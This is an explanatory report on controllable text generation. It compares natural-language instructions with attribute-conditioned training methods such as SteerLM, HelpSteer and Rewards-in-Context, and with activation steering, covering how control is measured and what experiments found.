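# Whether natural-language instructions make attribute-conditioned training redundant

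## Control of response style and what would make training redundant

Controllable text generation studies how to make a language model write in a chosen way. An *attribute* is any quality of a response that can vary in degree, such as formality, humor or length. For years, researchers usually controlled attributes through training. They labelled texts with their attributes and trained a model to predict each text given its labels, so that a user could later supply a label and get matching text. *Attribute-conditioned training* applies this method to responses labelled with scores.

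Then developers began to release models that follow requests written in ordinary language, so a user who wants a formal answer can now ask for one. If asking works as well, the labelling and extra training are unnecessary. This question hardly arose a few years ago. Zhang, Glass and He (2023), in *PCFG-Based Natural Language Interface Improves Generalization for Controlled Text Generation*, noted that plain instructions failed with moderately sized models unless someone modified the models first. Ashok and Poczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, observed that most research on control had dealt with base models, which have learned only to continue text. Most of the relevant experiments used models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

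### One request, three control signals

A developer who wants a company's support assistant to write fairly formally can put "be fairly formal" in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. Some settings that look like switches also work by adding instructions to the system prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small chat model whose "conversational mode" flag just adds a system instruction to keep responses concise and lightly formatted.

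With a model trained on attribute-conditioned data, the developer sends "formality: 3" instead. The model can respond to the number because its training paired many responses with formality scores. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used strings such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", with every score between 0 and 9.

Activation steering controls style by changing a model's *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes text, so the prompt needs no style instructions or scores. A researcher can compute a *steering vector* w by subtracting the average activations over ordinary responses from the average over formal ones. While the model writes, software replaces each activation h at a chosen layer with h + αw, where α is the *steering strength*. The model's weights don't change. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method, among others, with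 prompting and fine-tuning.

Words, scores and vectors are all *control signals*. But if a developer types "formality: 2/7" into the prompt of a model that has not been trained on scores, the number is just a terse instruction. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) used this kind of prompt as a baseline and compared it with a steering coefficient that ranged from −10 to 10.

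### Instruction tuning as training on conditions

In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect prompts with suitable responses and adjust a model's weights to make those responses more probable. *Instruction tuning* is supervised fine-tuning in which the prompts are requests in ordinary language. Developers often follow it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a *reward model* on people's preferences to score responses, then train the chat model to produce responses that score highly.

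That score is usually a single number. Dong and colleagues objected to this because it combines helpfulness, humor and toxicity and fixes the trade-off among them before anyone uses the model. A video game writer may want a very unpleasant character, but a model trained only toward high reward gives the writer no way to request a low score on one attribute. Dong and colleagues instead start with an *attribute scorer*, a model that takes a prompt and a response and predicts a separate score for each attribute.

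Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model P(y | x), the probability of a response y given a prompt x. Attribute-conditioned training teaches P(y | x, v), where v is the list of scores. If v is written as a phrase, such as "fairly formal, no jokes", and attached to the prompt, it becomes part of x and the two expressions become the same. Instruction tuning is itself training on conditions, with the conditions expressed in language. Some researchers do this deliberately. *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (2025) describes InstructCTG, a method that turns constraints into natural-language instructions and fine-tunes a model on them.

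Both approaches depend on training. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained on a broad range of conditions expressed in words, and attribute-conditioned training adds a narrow set of conditions, each with a measured level. Ordinary instruction data probably seldom tie a word like "fairly" to a measured level, so if scores have an advantage over words, this link is a likely source of it.

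### Four properties of control

At a minimum, a control signal should get the *direction* right, so that a request for more formality produces more formality. *Calibration* is a stricter requirement that the level in the output match the level requested. Steering vectors start at a disadvantage on calibration because nobody knows what level of behavior a strength of 2 produces until someone measures it. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled Qwen3-8B with a learned intervention whose strength is a "flow time". To get a trait score of 60 out of 100, they needed a flow time of about 0.61 for hallucinating, 0.87 for sycophancy and 1.22 for evil.

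*Independence* means that one attribute can change while the others stay where the user set them. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) used simple geometry to separate failures of independence from failures of calibration. Suppose a text scores 0.4 for both reading difficulty and formality, on scales from 0 to 1. The user wants difficulty at 0.6 and formality unchanged, but the rewrite scores 0.5 on both.

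- The text moved only 0.1 of the requested 0.2 in difficulty, so the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5.
- It also moved 0.1 in formality, which nobody requested. The total movement was √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and the side effect makes up 0.1 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71 of it.

The invented rewrite is no worse than real ones. For Llama-3.3-70B, which had the smallest side effects of the Llama models in the study's main test, the median share was 0.718. When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, the model tended to make it more formal too. The study measures formality by the mix of parts of speech, which is easy to audit but may not match what a reader would call formal.

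*Reliability* is the persistence of the other three properties across different prompts, different wordings of the same request and later turns of a conversation. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a reason to expect trouble with it. Imagine a model trained on two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit, with f standing for the source. Its prediction of the next word is then a weighted sum:

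P(next word | context) = Σ P(next word | context, f) · P(f | context), summed over both values of f.

The weights P(f | context) depend on the preceding text, so a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. A model that receives f as a separate input doesn't have to infer it from context, so the weights are no longer needed. Neither a system prompt nor a list of scores typed into the prompt provides this separation, because the model receives them in the same stream of text as the conversation. Training on scores may still make a model follow them more reliably, but only experiments can show whether it does.

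### Measuring control

Many studies measure direction through rankings. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, prompted models for the same text at five levels of an attribute, from 0 to 4. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, then compared the outputs two at a time and picked the one with more of the attribute. It judged each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the text that came first. Adding up the verdicts gives a ranking, and *Spearman correlation* measures how well that ranking agrees with the intended one. With n items and no ties the formula is

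ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's intended and judged rank. If the texts meant for levels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 come out in the order 0, 2, 1, 3, 4, two of them are off by one place. Then Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A value of 1 means perfect order, 0 no relation, and −1 the exact reverse.

A model can order its outputs perfectly and still be very poorly calibrated. Suppose requests for formality 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce texts at 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2. The rank correlation ρ is 1, but a reader would hardly notice any difference among the texts. Kim and Khalid (2026) found a similar pattern in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write to numeric targets for valence, or how pleasant the emotion in a text is, on a scale from −1 to +1. Requested and achieved valence had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. But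 the slope of achieved against requested valence was only 0.26, whereas perfect calibration would give a slope of 1. A request for the maximum valence of 1 produced about 0.19.

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between the requested and achieved levels, ignoring sign, and it reveals errors that a correlation misses. In the formality example, the distances are 1.8, 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 1.8, so the error is 1.08 on a scale only four points long. It also reveals a constant offset, which the slope misses. If a model's output is always exactly one point above the requested level, the slope is a perfect 1, but the mean absolute error is also 1. *Taming CATS* (Hubarava and Gao, 2026) adopted this measure for text simplification because the field's usual quality scores don't account for the reading level that the user requested.

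When Jin and colleagues requested sycophancy at 20, 40, 60 and 80 points from Qwen3-8B, they got averages of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5, a mean absolute error of about 3.6 points. Across seven traits and three models, the errors averaged between 4.7 and 6.2 points. These errors compare the requested score with the mean over ten responses to each of ten questions, so a single response can miss the target by much more. They also exclude targets that the calibration curve could not reach, which were half of the 28 targets for Gemma-3-4B.

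A method can also produce the requested style but answer badly. To penalize this, Wu and colleagues had a judge model score each response 0, 1 or 2 on how well it incorporates the requested concept (the *concept score*), how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. They combined the scores with a *harmonic mean*, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 1, 2 and 2 give 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, a little below the ordinary average of 1.67. Any zero makes the whole result 0, so a fluent response in the right style that ignores the question scores 0. The concept score has only three levels, though, so it shows whether a quality is present but little about its degree, and a method can do best on this measure without being able to tell formality 2 from formality 3.

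### What "redundant" could mean

The claim that instructions have made attribute-conditioned training redundant runs together three questions:

- Does an instruction-tuned model need any further training on attributes?
- If developers do train it further, do scores work better than words?
- Does training of either kind add a precision that plain prompting lacks?

There is evidence that further training helps at least some models. Gendron, Guibon and d'Aquin (2026), in *Ontology-Driven Control of Conversational Agents with a Use-Case for Job Interview Practice*, fine-tuned models on language level, emotional charge and emotional polarity, and found that the models then complied better with requests for those qualities. Chang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B on requests to change reading difficulty or formality. The average distance between the requested and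 the achieved position fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all of that improvement came from better calibration, while side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's figure for side effects was low partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases. The requests in that experiment were in words, so the result is evidence for further training but not for expressing requests as scores.

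Testing whether scores work better than words requires a *matched comparison*, in which both versions share the same base model, data and test. Zhang and colleagues ran an early one with GPT-2 small, a far weaker model than any current assistant. It wrote news on the requested topic 90.7% of the time when trained on fixed category labels and 93.3% when trained on worded commands. On the sentiment of restaurant and shop reviews, the labels did better by less than a percentage point. The experiment tested categories rather than degrees, so it leaves open whether numbers specify degree better than adverbs do. Kim and Khalid tested degrees, but both of their versions used a numeric target, supplied either as text or as an embedding (a learned set of input numbers) placed before the prompt. Both versions undershot the target, and the embedding did no better than the text.

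Plain prompting could be more precise. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) gave a model ten intensity words and recorded the size of the numeric change it made in response to each. The ten words produced only five distinct typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced a typical change of 0.50, and "moderately" produced a smaller one, 0.45. The test measured numeric actions, not prose, but a user who asks for "somewhat formal" relies on the same vocabulary.

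*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) tested natural-language instructions by prompting gpt-5-mini, grok-4.1-fast and gemini-3-flash for texts at five difficulty levels. All three models wrote texts that were about 2 to 3 grade points too simple at the two easiest levels and 9 to 12 points too difficult at the two hardest. The errors followed the same pattern in every model, which makes them correctable.

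Training on numbers does not remove such errors by itself, as the slope of 0.26 for valence shows. Kim and Khalid traced that failure to the training examples, which rarely contained strong emotion. When they requested extreme targets more often and sampled more varied candidate responses, the slope rose to 0.40. Hubarava and Gao found the same problem in text simplification. Their models learned to hit a reading level but controlled compression poorly, because the training texts had all been shortened by similar amounts.

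## How models are trained to follow attribute scores

Attribute-conditioned training needs many scored responses, but most conversation datasets have no scores. SteerLM, by Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, addresses this by training one model to score responses and another to generate responses that match given scores. Several later methods use variations of this approach.

### SteerLM's four steps

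The first step trains the attribute scorer. Dong and colleagues started from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset in which volunteers had rated each response on 13 attributes. They used all 48,800 conversations but only seven of the attributes: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humor and inappropriateness. The original ratings ran from 0 to 1. Dong and colleagues rescaled them to whole numbers from 0 to 9 and wrote them out as a line of text. In this format, a request for a good answer with a fair amount of humor looks like this:

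`quality:9,toxicity:0,humor:6,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:9,not_appropriate:0`

The scorer is itself a language model. It reads a prompt x and a response y and learns to write the line of scores v, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training minimizes the loss

L = −Σ log P(v_t | x, y, v_<t),

where v_t is the token at position t and v_<t stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the scorer gives more probability to the scores that people chose.

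In the second step, the scorer labels other data. Dong and colleagues applied it to HH-RLHF, which has 348,600 conversations without attribute scores. They also replaced the human scores in Open Assistant with predicted ones. Volunteers make mistakes, and some are stricter than others, so the researchers expected a model trained on everyone's ratings to even out the differences.

The third step is the attribute-conditioned training itself. Scores and response trade places, so that the scores are now given and the response is what the model must predict:

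L = −Σ log P(y_t | v, x, y_<t).

The template puts the line of scores right after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In a longer conversation, each response has its own line of scores. Only the response counts toward the loss. Bad responses are also useful, because an insulting answer labelled "toxicity:8" shows the model what a score of 8 looks like. Dong and colleagues trained their main models from NVIDIA's 43-billion-parameter base model and Llama 2 13B, and also trained models with 8 and 22 billion parameters.

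The last step trains the model on its own output. Dong and colleagues listed the score combinations that occurred in the training data and kept those with quality at 9. For each training prompt, they had the model write several responses under combinations drawn at random from that list. They then had the scorer rate the responses and fine-tuned the model again, using the scores the responses received as labels rather than the scores requested. A response requested at humor 9 but rated 4 becomes a training example for humor 4. Castillo and colleagues did something similar in 2026. They had a generator write responses steered toward random concepts, then took the training conditions from the finished text rather than from those concepts.

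Relabelling of this kind keeps the labels accurate, but training never penalizes the model for missing a request. SteerLM's developers tried to fix this weakness a year later.

### What the SteerLM experiments measured

Dong and colleagues put 80 questions to each model. GPT-4 read each answer next to one from ChatGPT 3.5 and scored both from 1 to 10, and the result was the model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT's. Starting from ordinary fine-tuning on Open Assistant, they added one component at a time to the 43-billion-parameter model:

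| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| Open Assistant without attribute labels | 79.7% |
| + human attribute labels | 96.2% |
| + fine-tuning on the 3,400 best-rated responses | 98.1% |
| + scorer's labels in place of human ones | 102.7% |
| + HH-RLHF and a small set of questions about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| + training on the model's own responses | 104.2% |

The labels brought by far the largest gain, but the SteerLM models used the same settings for every question, with quality and helpfulness at 9 and all other attributes at 0. Open Assistant contains both good and poor answers, and a model trained on them without labels learns to imitate both. With labels, it can learn which answers are good and then be prompted to write only that kind. Avoiding poor answers is valuable, but reinforcement learning from human feedback serves the same purpose, and letting a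 user choose a style is a separate matter.

A group of 12 volunteers also preferred the SteerLM model to ChatGPT 3.5 in a blind comparison, giving it an expected win rate of 59%. But its answers were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's, and Dong and colleagues noted that GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers when used as a judge.

Two smaller experiments did change the settings. For the first, Dong and colleagues took 100 conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, and ran the opening turns at four toxicity settings. The Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier that gives scores from 0 to 1, rated the replies:

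| Toxicity setting | Average toxicity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT 3.5 averaged 0.066 on the same prompts. Raising the setting moved the average in the right direction at every step, but by only 0.04 from lowest to highest. More than half of that change came between 0 and 3, so a user would probably not notice the difference between 6 and 9.

The humor test used two prompts. When asked for a good way to spend a day, the model gave a plain list of activities at low humor settings. At 6 it added a joking reminder to brush your teeth, and at 9 it answered that the best way was to spend it with the user. When prompted with "Tell me a joke", the model told one at 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues present this as an advantage for a chatbot that has to stay formal. The drawback is that a low score could override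 a user's explicit request in the same prompt.

These experiments can't show whether scores control style better than words do. Both included ChatGPT, but nobody asked it or the SteerLM model in words to be funnier or more toxic. The experiments are also weak evidence of calibration. Labroo and colleagues credit SteerLM with "excellent calibration", but the toxicity test measured output on a different scale from the setting, and toxicity changed very little as the setting changed. The other test used only two prompts, too few to establish anything about humor.

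### HelpSteer

Humor and creativity are welcome in a story and often unwelcome in a business document. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected ratings for attributes that apply to nearly any request. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on each of these:

- *Helpfulness* is how useful the response is overall.
- *Correctness* means that the response has no factual errors and covers everything the prompt asked for.
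- *Coherence* is consistency and clarity, without contradiction or repetition.
- *Complexity* runs from language a child could understand to the language of an expert.
- *Verbosity* is the amount of detail, from terse to wordy.

Correctness had a correlation of 0.85 with helpfulness, compared with only 0.24 for complexity and 0.26 for verbosity. Complexity and verbosity come closest to what this report means by style, since a reader may reasonably want more or less of either, whereas almost nobody wants less correctness.

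Wang and colleagues also simplified the training. Their scorer, built on Llama 2 13B, outputs each score as a number instead of as a line of text. They dropped SteerLM's fourth step because it added little. The resulting Llama 2 70B model scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions graded by GPT-4. Llama 2 70B trained on Open Assistant without labels scored 6.29, and one trained with reinforcement learning on HH-RLHF scored 7.21 and needed five times as much computing. They again used one group of settings for the whole benchmark, with all five HelpSteer attributes set to 4.

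To see whether the model used each attribute, the researchers retrained it without the labels for one attribute at a time. Without verbosity labels, the average response shrank from 1,193 to 1,022 characters. Without complexity labels, the reading level fell from grade 8.7 to 8.0 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates US school grade from word and sentence length. Removing the correctness labels raised the reading level to 9.0 but lowered the score on MT-Bench, which measures answer quality, to 6.92.

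They also varied the settings. Raising verbosity lengthened the average response from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising complexity moved the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1, but the sample answers differ more than that. Asked what gravity is, the model described a force that pulls everything together at low complexity, and brought in the curvature of spacetime at high complexity. Flesch-Kincaid scores don't reflect harder ideas expressed in short words, so they may understate the control. As with SteerLM, they didn't test the obvious alternative of asking for a short answer or an explanation for a beginner.

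### SteerLM 2.0

Plain conditioning trains a model to make finished responses more probable given their correct scores. The model does not write its own responses during this training, so it is never penalized for writing one that misses the requested scores. Most words in a response are also predictable from the prompt and the preceding words, so a model can get a fairly low loss while making little use of the scores. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that the original SteerLM method does not explicitly make responses match the requested attributes, and proposes SteerLM 2.0 as a remedy.

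They began by working out what a perfectly obedient model would do. By Bayes' rule,

P(y | v, x) ∝ P(v | x, y) · P(y | x).

On the right, P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary model gives response y to prompt x, and P(v | x, y) is the scorer's probability that the response has the requested scores v. The ideal model therefore weights the ordinary model's probability for each response by how likely that response is to have the requested scores.

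The scorer outputs single numbers, so Wang and colleagues had to turn each one into a probability. They used a *beta distribution*, a curve defined between 0 and 1. They rescaled the score to a value r in that range and set the curve's two parameters to 24r and 24(1 − r), which fitted the spread of the training data. For example, a predicted verbosity of 2 out of 4 becomes a curve centered on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so a request for verbosity 2 gets a high probability and a request for 4 gets almost none.

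Training moves the actual model Q toward the ideal model P by reducing the *KL divergence* between them,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y | v, x) · log [P(y | v, x) / Q(y | v, x)],

summed over all possible responses. It is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Nobody can sum over every possible response, so Wang and colleagues estimated how to change Q from ten sampled responses per prompt. The samples come from a model Q′ that has already had the original SteerLM training, and each response y_i gets two weights:

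- w_i = P(v | x, y_i) · P(y_i | x) / Q′(y_i | v, x), which compares the ideal model with the model that produced the sample.
- b_i = Q(y_i | v, x) / Q′(y_i | v, x), which does the same for the model in training.

Each set of weights is divided by its total so that the weights in each set add up to 1. Training then raises the probability of responses for which w is greater than b and lowers it for the rest.

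Suppose there are three samples instead of ten, and an ordinary model and Q′ give each of them the same probability. The scorer gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of having the requested scores, so those are also the w weights. Q and Q′ are identical at the start of training, so every b weight is 1/3. The differences between the w and b weights are about +0.27, −0.03 and −0.23. Training therefore makes the first response more likely, barely changes the second and makes the third less likely. Under SteerLM's fourth step, each of the three would have been a positive example for whatever scores it got.

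The two approaches are closer in theory than this suggests. If the training data already contained responses in the proportions the formula specifies, the KL loss would reduce to the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss. Wang and colleagues argue that real data generally don't match those proportions.

They compared SteerLM 2.0 with two common ways of training on preferences. *Proximal policy optimization* (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a model to earn higher scores from a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses pairs of responses instead of reinforcement learning, and trains the model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. All the models started from Llama 3 70B.

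| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0, second round | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 scored highest on MT-Bench, where many questions contain several requirements. Wang and colleagues also used MT-Bench to choose which version of a model to keep, so a lead there is less impressive than a lead on another benchmark would be. SteerLM 2.0 trailed plain supervised fine-tuning on the other three benchmarks, although the gap on Arena Hard is well within the margin of error.

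The same experiments also suggest that attribute labels help largely by separating good answers from bad, and so help less when few answers are bad. On Open Assistant, where the quality of answers is uneven, SteerLM raised the MT-Bench score from 6.75 to 7.44. On a newer dataset in which a strong model had written most of the answers, it raised the score from 7.96 to 8.17.

In principle the method calls for many combinations of target scores, but Wang and colleagues trained the model toward only one, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2. The KL loss directly addresses the problem of responses that miss the requested scores, but they did not test user control, such as whether a user who asks for verbosity 1 or 3 is more likely to get it.

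### Rewards-in-Context

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, used almost the same training for a different purpose. They wanted one model to serve people with different priorities, such as someone who cares mostly about harmlessness and someone who prefers humor.

Rewards-in-Context takes its labels from separate reward models, one for each quality. It rescales each reward to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the dataset, rounds it to one decimal place, and adds it to the end of the prompt after a marker that identifies the reward. Supervised fine-tuning then proceeds as in SteerLM's third step. A target of 1.5 for humor means 1.5 standard deviations above the dataset's average humor reward.

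Few responses in ordinary data score highly on two competing rewards, so training has a second stage in which the model writes new responses. One target score is set at random and the others are set to their maximum. The reward models then score the new responses. Yang and colleagues discard any response that falls below a threshold on every reward, for example the 70th percentile, and fine-tune the model on the rest and the best of the original data.

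Users don't choose the target scores themselves. They give each reward a weight w for its importance, with the weights adding up to 1, and a rule converts the weights to targets. With N rewards, the target for each is

- the maximum found in the training data, if w ≥ 1/N;
- min + N · w · (max − min), if w < 1/N.

If helpfulness and humor rewards both range from −2 to 2, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the helpfulness target is 2 and the humor target is −2 + 2 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.4. A simple proportional rule would set the targets at 0.8 and −0.8, both lower than the model may be able to reach. The proportional rule produced worse results in Yang and colleagues' tests.

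Rewards-in-Context was tested on Llama 2 7B, with 2,000 prompts for each task, against two alternatives. One trains a separate model with reinforcement learning for every set of weights. The other, Rewarded Soups, trains one model per reward and averages their parameters. Plotting each method's average rewards at different weights showed its *Pareto front*, the set of results in which no reward can rise without another falling. Rewards-in-Context had a better front than either alternative, both for assistant conversations and for summaries of Reddit posts. It took 153 GPU hours with two rounds of the second stage, compared with 623 for Rewarded Soups and 1,477 for separate models covering five sets of weights.

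A method can have an excellent Pareto front and still be poorly calibrated, because the front shows how good the available compromises are, not whether a target of 0.4 produces a response that scores 0.4. Yang and colleagues did compare requested and achieved values when they trained on a single reward, and found that the two rose together.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Later researchers have mostly kept conditioning but questioned the use of numbers in the prompt. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *UC-MOA* that Rewards-in-Context relies on fine numerical distinctions and that language models are bad at them. They train a library of functions that each value the rewards differently, and label every response with the index of the function that ranks it highest. They give the model only that index, which serves as a name for a kind of response.

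Twelve raters compared the two methods on five prompts that asked for something funny or helpful, and preferred UC-MOA in 46 of 60 votes. Five prompts are very few, and votes on the same pair of answers are not independent. UC-MOA also replaces the weights with more flexible functions, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of removing the numbers. It used 11.3 GPU hours, compared with 20.3 for Rewards-in-Context on the same task, again with Llama 2 7B.

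Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, found a more basic fault when they tested Rewards-in-Context on Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters: raising the weight on a reward sometimes lowered its score. The rule for converting weights into target scores may be part of the reason. With two rewards, the favored one reaches its maximum target at a weight of 0.5, and raising the weight further only lowers the other target. If the favored score then falls, the change in the other target caused it, so the two scores are not controlled independently. Xu and colleagues keep the weights out of the prompt. A small network turns them into a vector, and the software adds it to the model's last layer of activations before the model picks each word. They report smoother trade-offs, with only occasional small reversals.

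Other methods build the preference weights into the model's parameters. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the field into methods that describe the user's preferences in the prompt and methods that build them into the parameters, for instance by inserting the weights into the attention layers, where a model relates words to one another. Methods of the second kind don't rely on the model reading a number correctly, but they require access to its internals, whereas a line of scores can be entered as ordinary text.

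*Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025), a successor to SteerLM, adapts SteerLM's third step by replacing the scores with written comments. It trains a model on an instruction, a response and someone's comment on the response, with the comment placed before the instruction as the condition. A user can then supply the comment they would want to make about the response, such as "clear and concise", and the model writes a response to fit.

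### What a score means

A model learns what "humor 6" means only from the responses that carried that label, which the scorer usually assigned. If the scorer mistakes exclamation marks for humor, the model learns to write exclamation marks when asked for humor. The humor reward in Cheng and colleagues' tests came from a model named "humor-no-humor". If that model separates jokes from other text, as its name suggests, a higher score means that a text is more recognizably a joke, but not necessarily a funnier one.

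The meaning of an attribute score also depends on the training data. Responses in HelpSteer averaged 497 characters and a verbosity rating of 1.5. Responses in HelpSteer2 were three times as long, averaging 1,493 characters, but their average verbosity rating was only 2.0. With the new data, Wang and colleagues got better responses by lowering their default verbosity setting from 4 to 2. A developer who used the old setting with the new model would have asked for something quite different.

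One annotator's slip or unusual strictness does little harm, because it tends to average out when a scorer learns from thousands of ratings. Dong and colleagues even got better results from predicted labels than from the human labels they replaced. But errors that annotators share remain, as does disagreement about what an attribute means. HelpSteer2 measures agreement between its annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. After extensive filtering, kappa was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, which are among the attributes a user would most plausibly want to adjust.

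Scorers that rate several attributes also tend to be less accurate than reward models that give a single overall score, according to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025). Choices between two responses are easier to collect than ratings on many scales, so the single-score models have more data to learn from. Cheng and colleagues list dependence on the quality of the reward models among the limitations of their method, since noise or bias in those models carries through to each response's label.

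An evaluation can hide these errors if it uses the same scorer as the training. Dong and colleagues checked toxicity with an outside classifier, whose scores could have differed from those of their own. Yang and colleagues scored their outputs with the same reward models that had labeled the training data, so if one of those models scores humor incorrectly, the responses it scores incorrectly would count as successes.

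## Instructions and trained attribute lists compared on the same task

The belief that instructions have made dedicated control methods unnecessary comes in large part from a 2024 benchmark by Ashok and Poczos. They collected 17 datasets of writing tasks and used some of them to compare nine approaches, mostly with Mistral 7B Instruct. Prompting beat the dedicated methods on most tasks and matched a human writer on most stylistic ones. But none of those methods was attribute-conditioned training, and later experiments that involve training have had more mixed results.

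### Prompting and dedicated control methods

Two of the nine approaches were prompts. One asked for the quality, as in "make the output have a positive sentiment", and the other added two examples. Four were dedicated control methods, which alter the model's choice of words as it writes without changing its weights. FUDGE, for example, trains a classifier to estimate how likely an unfinished text is to have the requested quality once finished, then makes words that raise the estimate more likely. The other three were the model's ordinary output with no request, a method that generates several outputs and keeps the one with the best classifier score, and a human.

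For each style task, paid raters scored up to 50 outputs per approach from 1 to 10, with three raters for each output. These are the averages for Mistral 7B Instruct:

| Requested quality | No request | Best dedicated method | Instruction alone | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not toxic | – | 7.48 | 7.86 | 7.92 |
| Positive | – | 7.53 | 8.11 | 8.04 |
| About world news | 6.79 | 7.21 | 7.89 | 7.84 |
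| Sensationalist | 7.08 | 7.18 | 7.20 | 7.24 |
| Exciting | 6.76 | 7.03 | 7.53 | 7.44 |
| Ironic | 6.92 | – | 7.65 | 7.91 |

Prompting with an instruction did better than the dedicated methods wherever Ashok and Poczos tested both, but on sensationalism the margin was only 0.02. Scores on that task barely distinguish good control from none, since text written without any instruction about sensationalism scored almost as well as the human-written text. Prompting also did better with Falcon 7B and MPT 7B, which they tested only on toxicity and sentiment. The human-written text is a modest standard because the paper's first author was the only writer.

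Requests about structure went much worse, even on tasks that people find easy. On one set of prompts, Mistral wrote exactly two sentences 92% of the time when asked to, but it wrote exactly five words only 12% of the time and never used exactly two verbs.

Ashok and Poczos's benchmark shows that asking a model for a quality works better than adjusting its word choices from outside. They left methods based on tuning for future work, so the benchmark can't show whether asking works better than training. They also requested each quality at only one level, so it doesn't test how well instructions control degree.

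*A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles* (Lorandi and Belz, 2026) ran 12 systems on the same prompts and scored sentiment and topic with three classifiers. Some systems built for controlled generation did better than prompted models. Prior CTG, which trains a learned prefix for each attribute, produced the requested sentiment 92.6% of the time, using a version of GPT-2 about 200 times smaller than Llama 2 70B Chat. Llama 2 reached 90.7% with its better prompt, and Falcon 40B Instruct reached 79.8%. The gap was far wider on topic, where Prior CTG scored 84.3%, Llama 2 55.6% and Falcon 45.9%. A model trained to insert given words included all four requested words every time, compared with 28% of the time for Llama 2.

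The topic result probably reflects a difference in definitions as well as skill. All three topic classifiers had learned their categories from AG News, which sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A prompted model gets only the word "World", whereas a system trained on labelled articles can learn which ones AG News puts in that category. World and business were indeed among the weakest topics for most systems, though not for Prior CTG. Training is useful when the label alone doesn't define the category. Two examples in the prompt were no substitute for it, and Llama 2's score fell to 51.1% when Lorandi and Belz added them.

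Training on labels did not guarantee success either. CTRL, an early model trained with a control code at the start of each text, is the closest system in the study to attribute-conditioned training. It got the topic right only 40.6% of the time, although it had no code for world news and used "Finance" and "Legal" for business. DExperts, one of the methods that prompting beat in 2024, scored 50.4% on sentiment, which is about chance, so prompting may have had some weak competition in the earlier benchmark. The prompted models, Llama 2 and Falcon, date from 2023, and current models would very likely do better on all of these requests.

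*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) also separates training from adjustments made while the model writes. It measured style by perplexity, which is lower when a text is closer to the target style. For *Don Quixote*, adjusting word probabilities improved the style score by 24.7%, and prompting improved it by 76.7%. For news headlines, the adjustments didn't help at any strength, but LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, improved the score by 93.3% and did better than prompting. So the methods that lost to prompting in 2024 were probably not the strongest alternatives to it.

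### A matched comparison of words and lists

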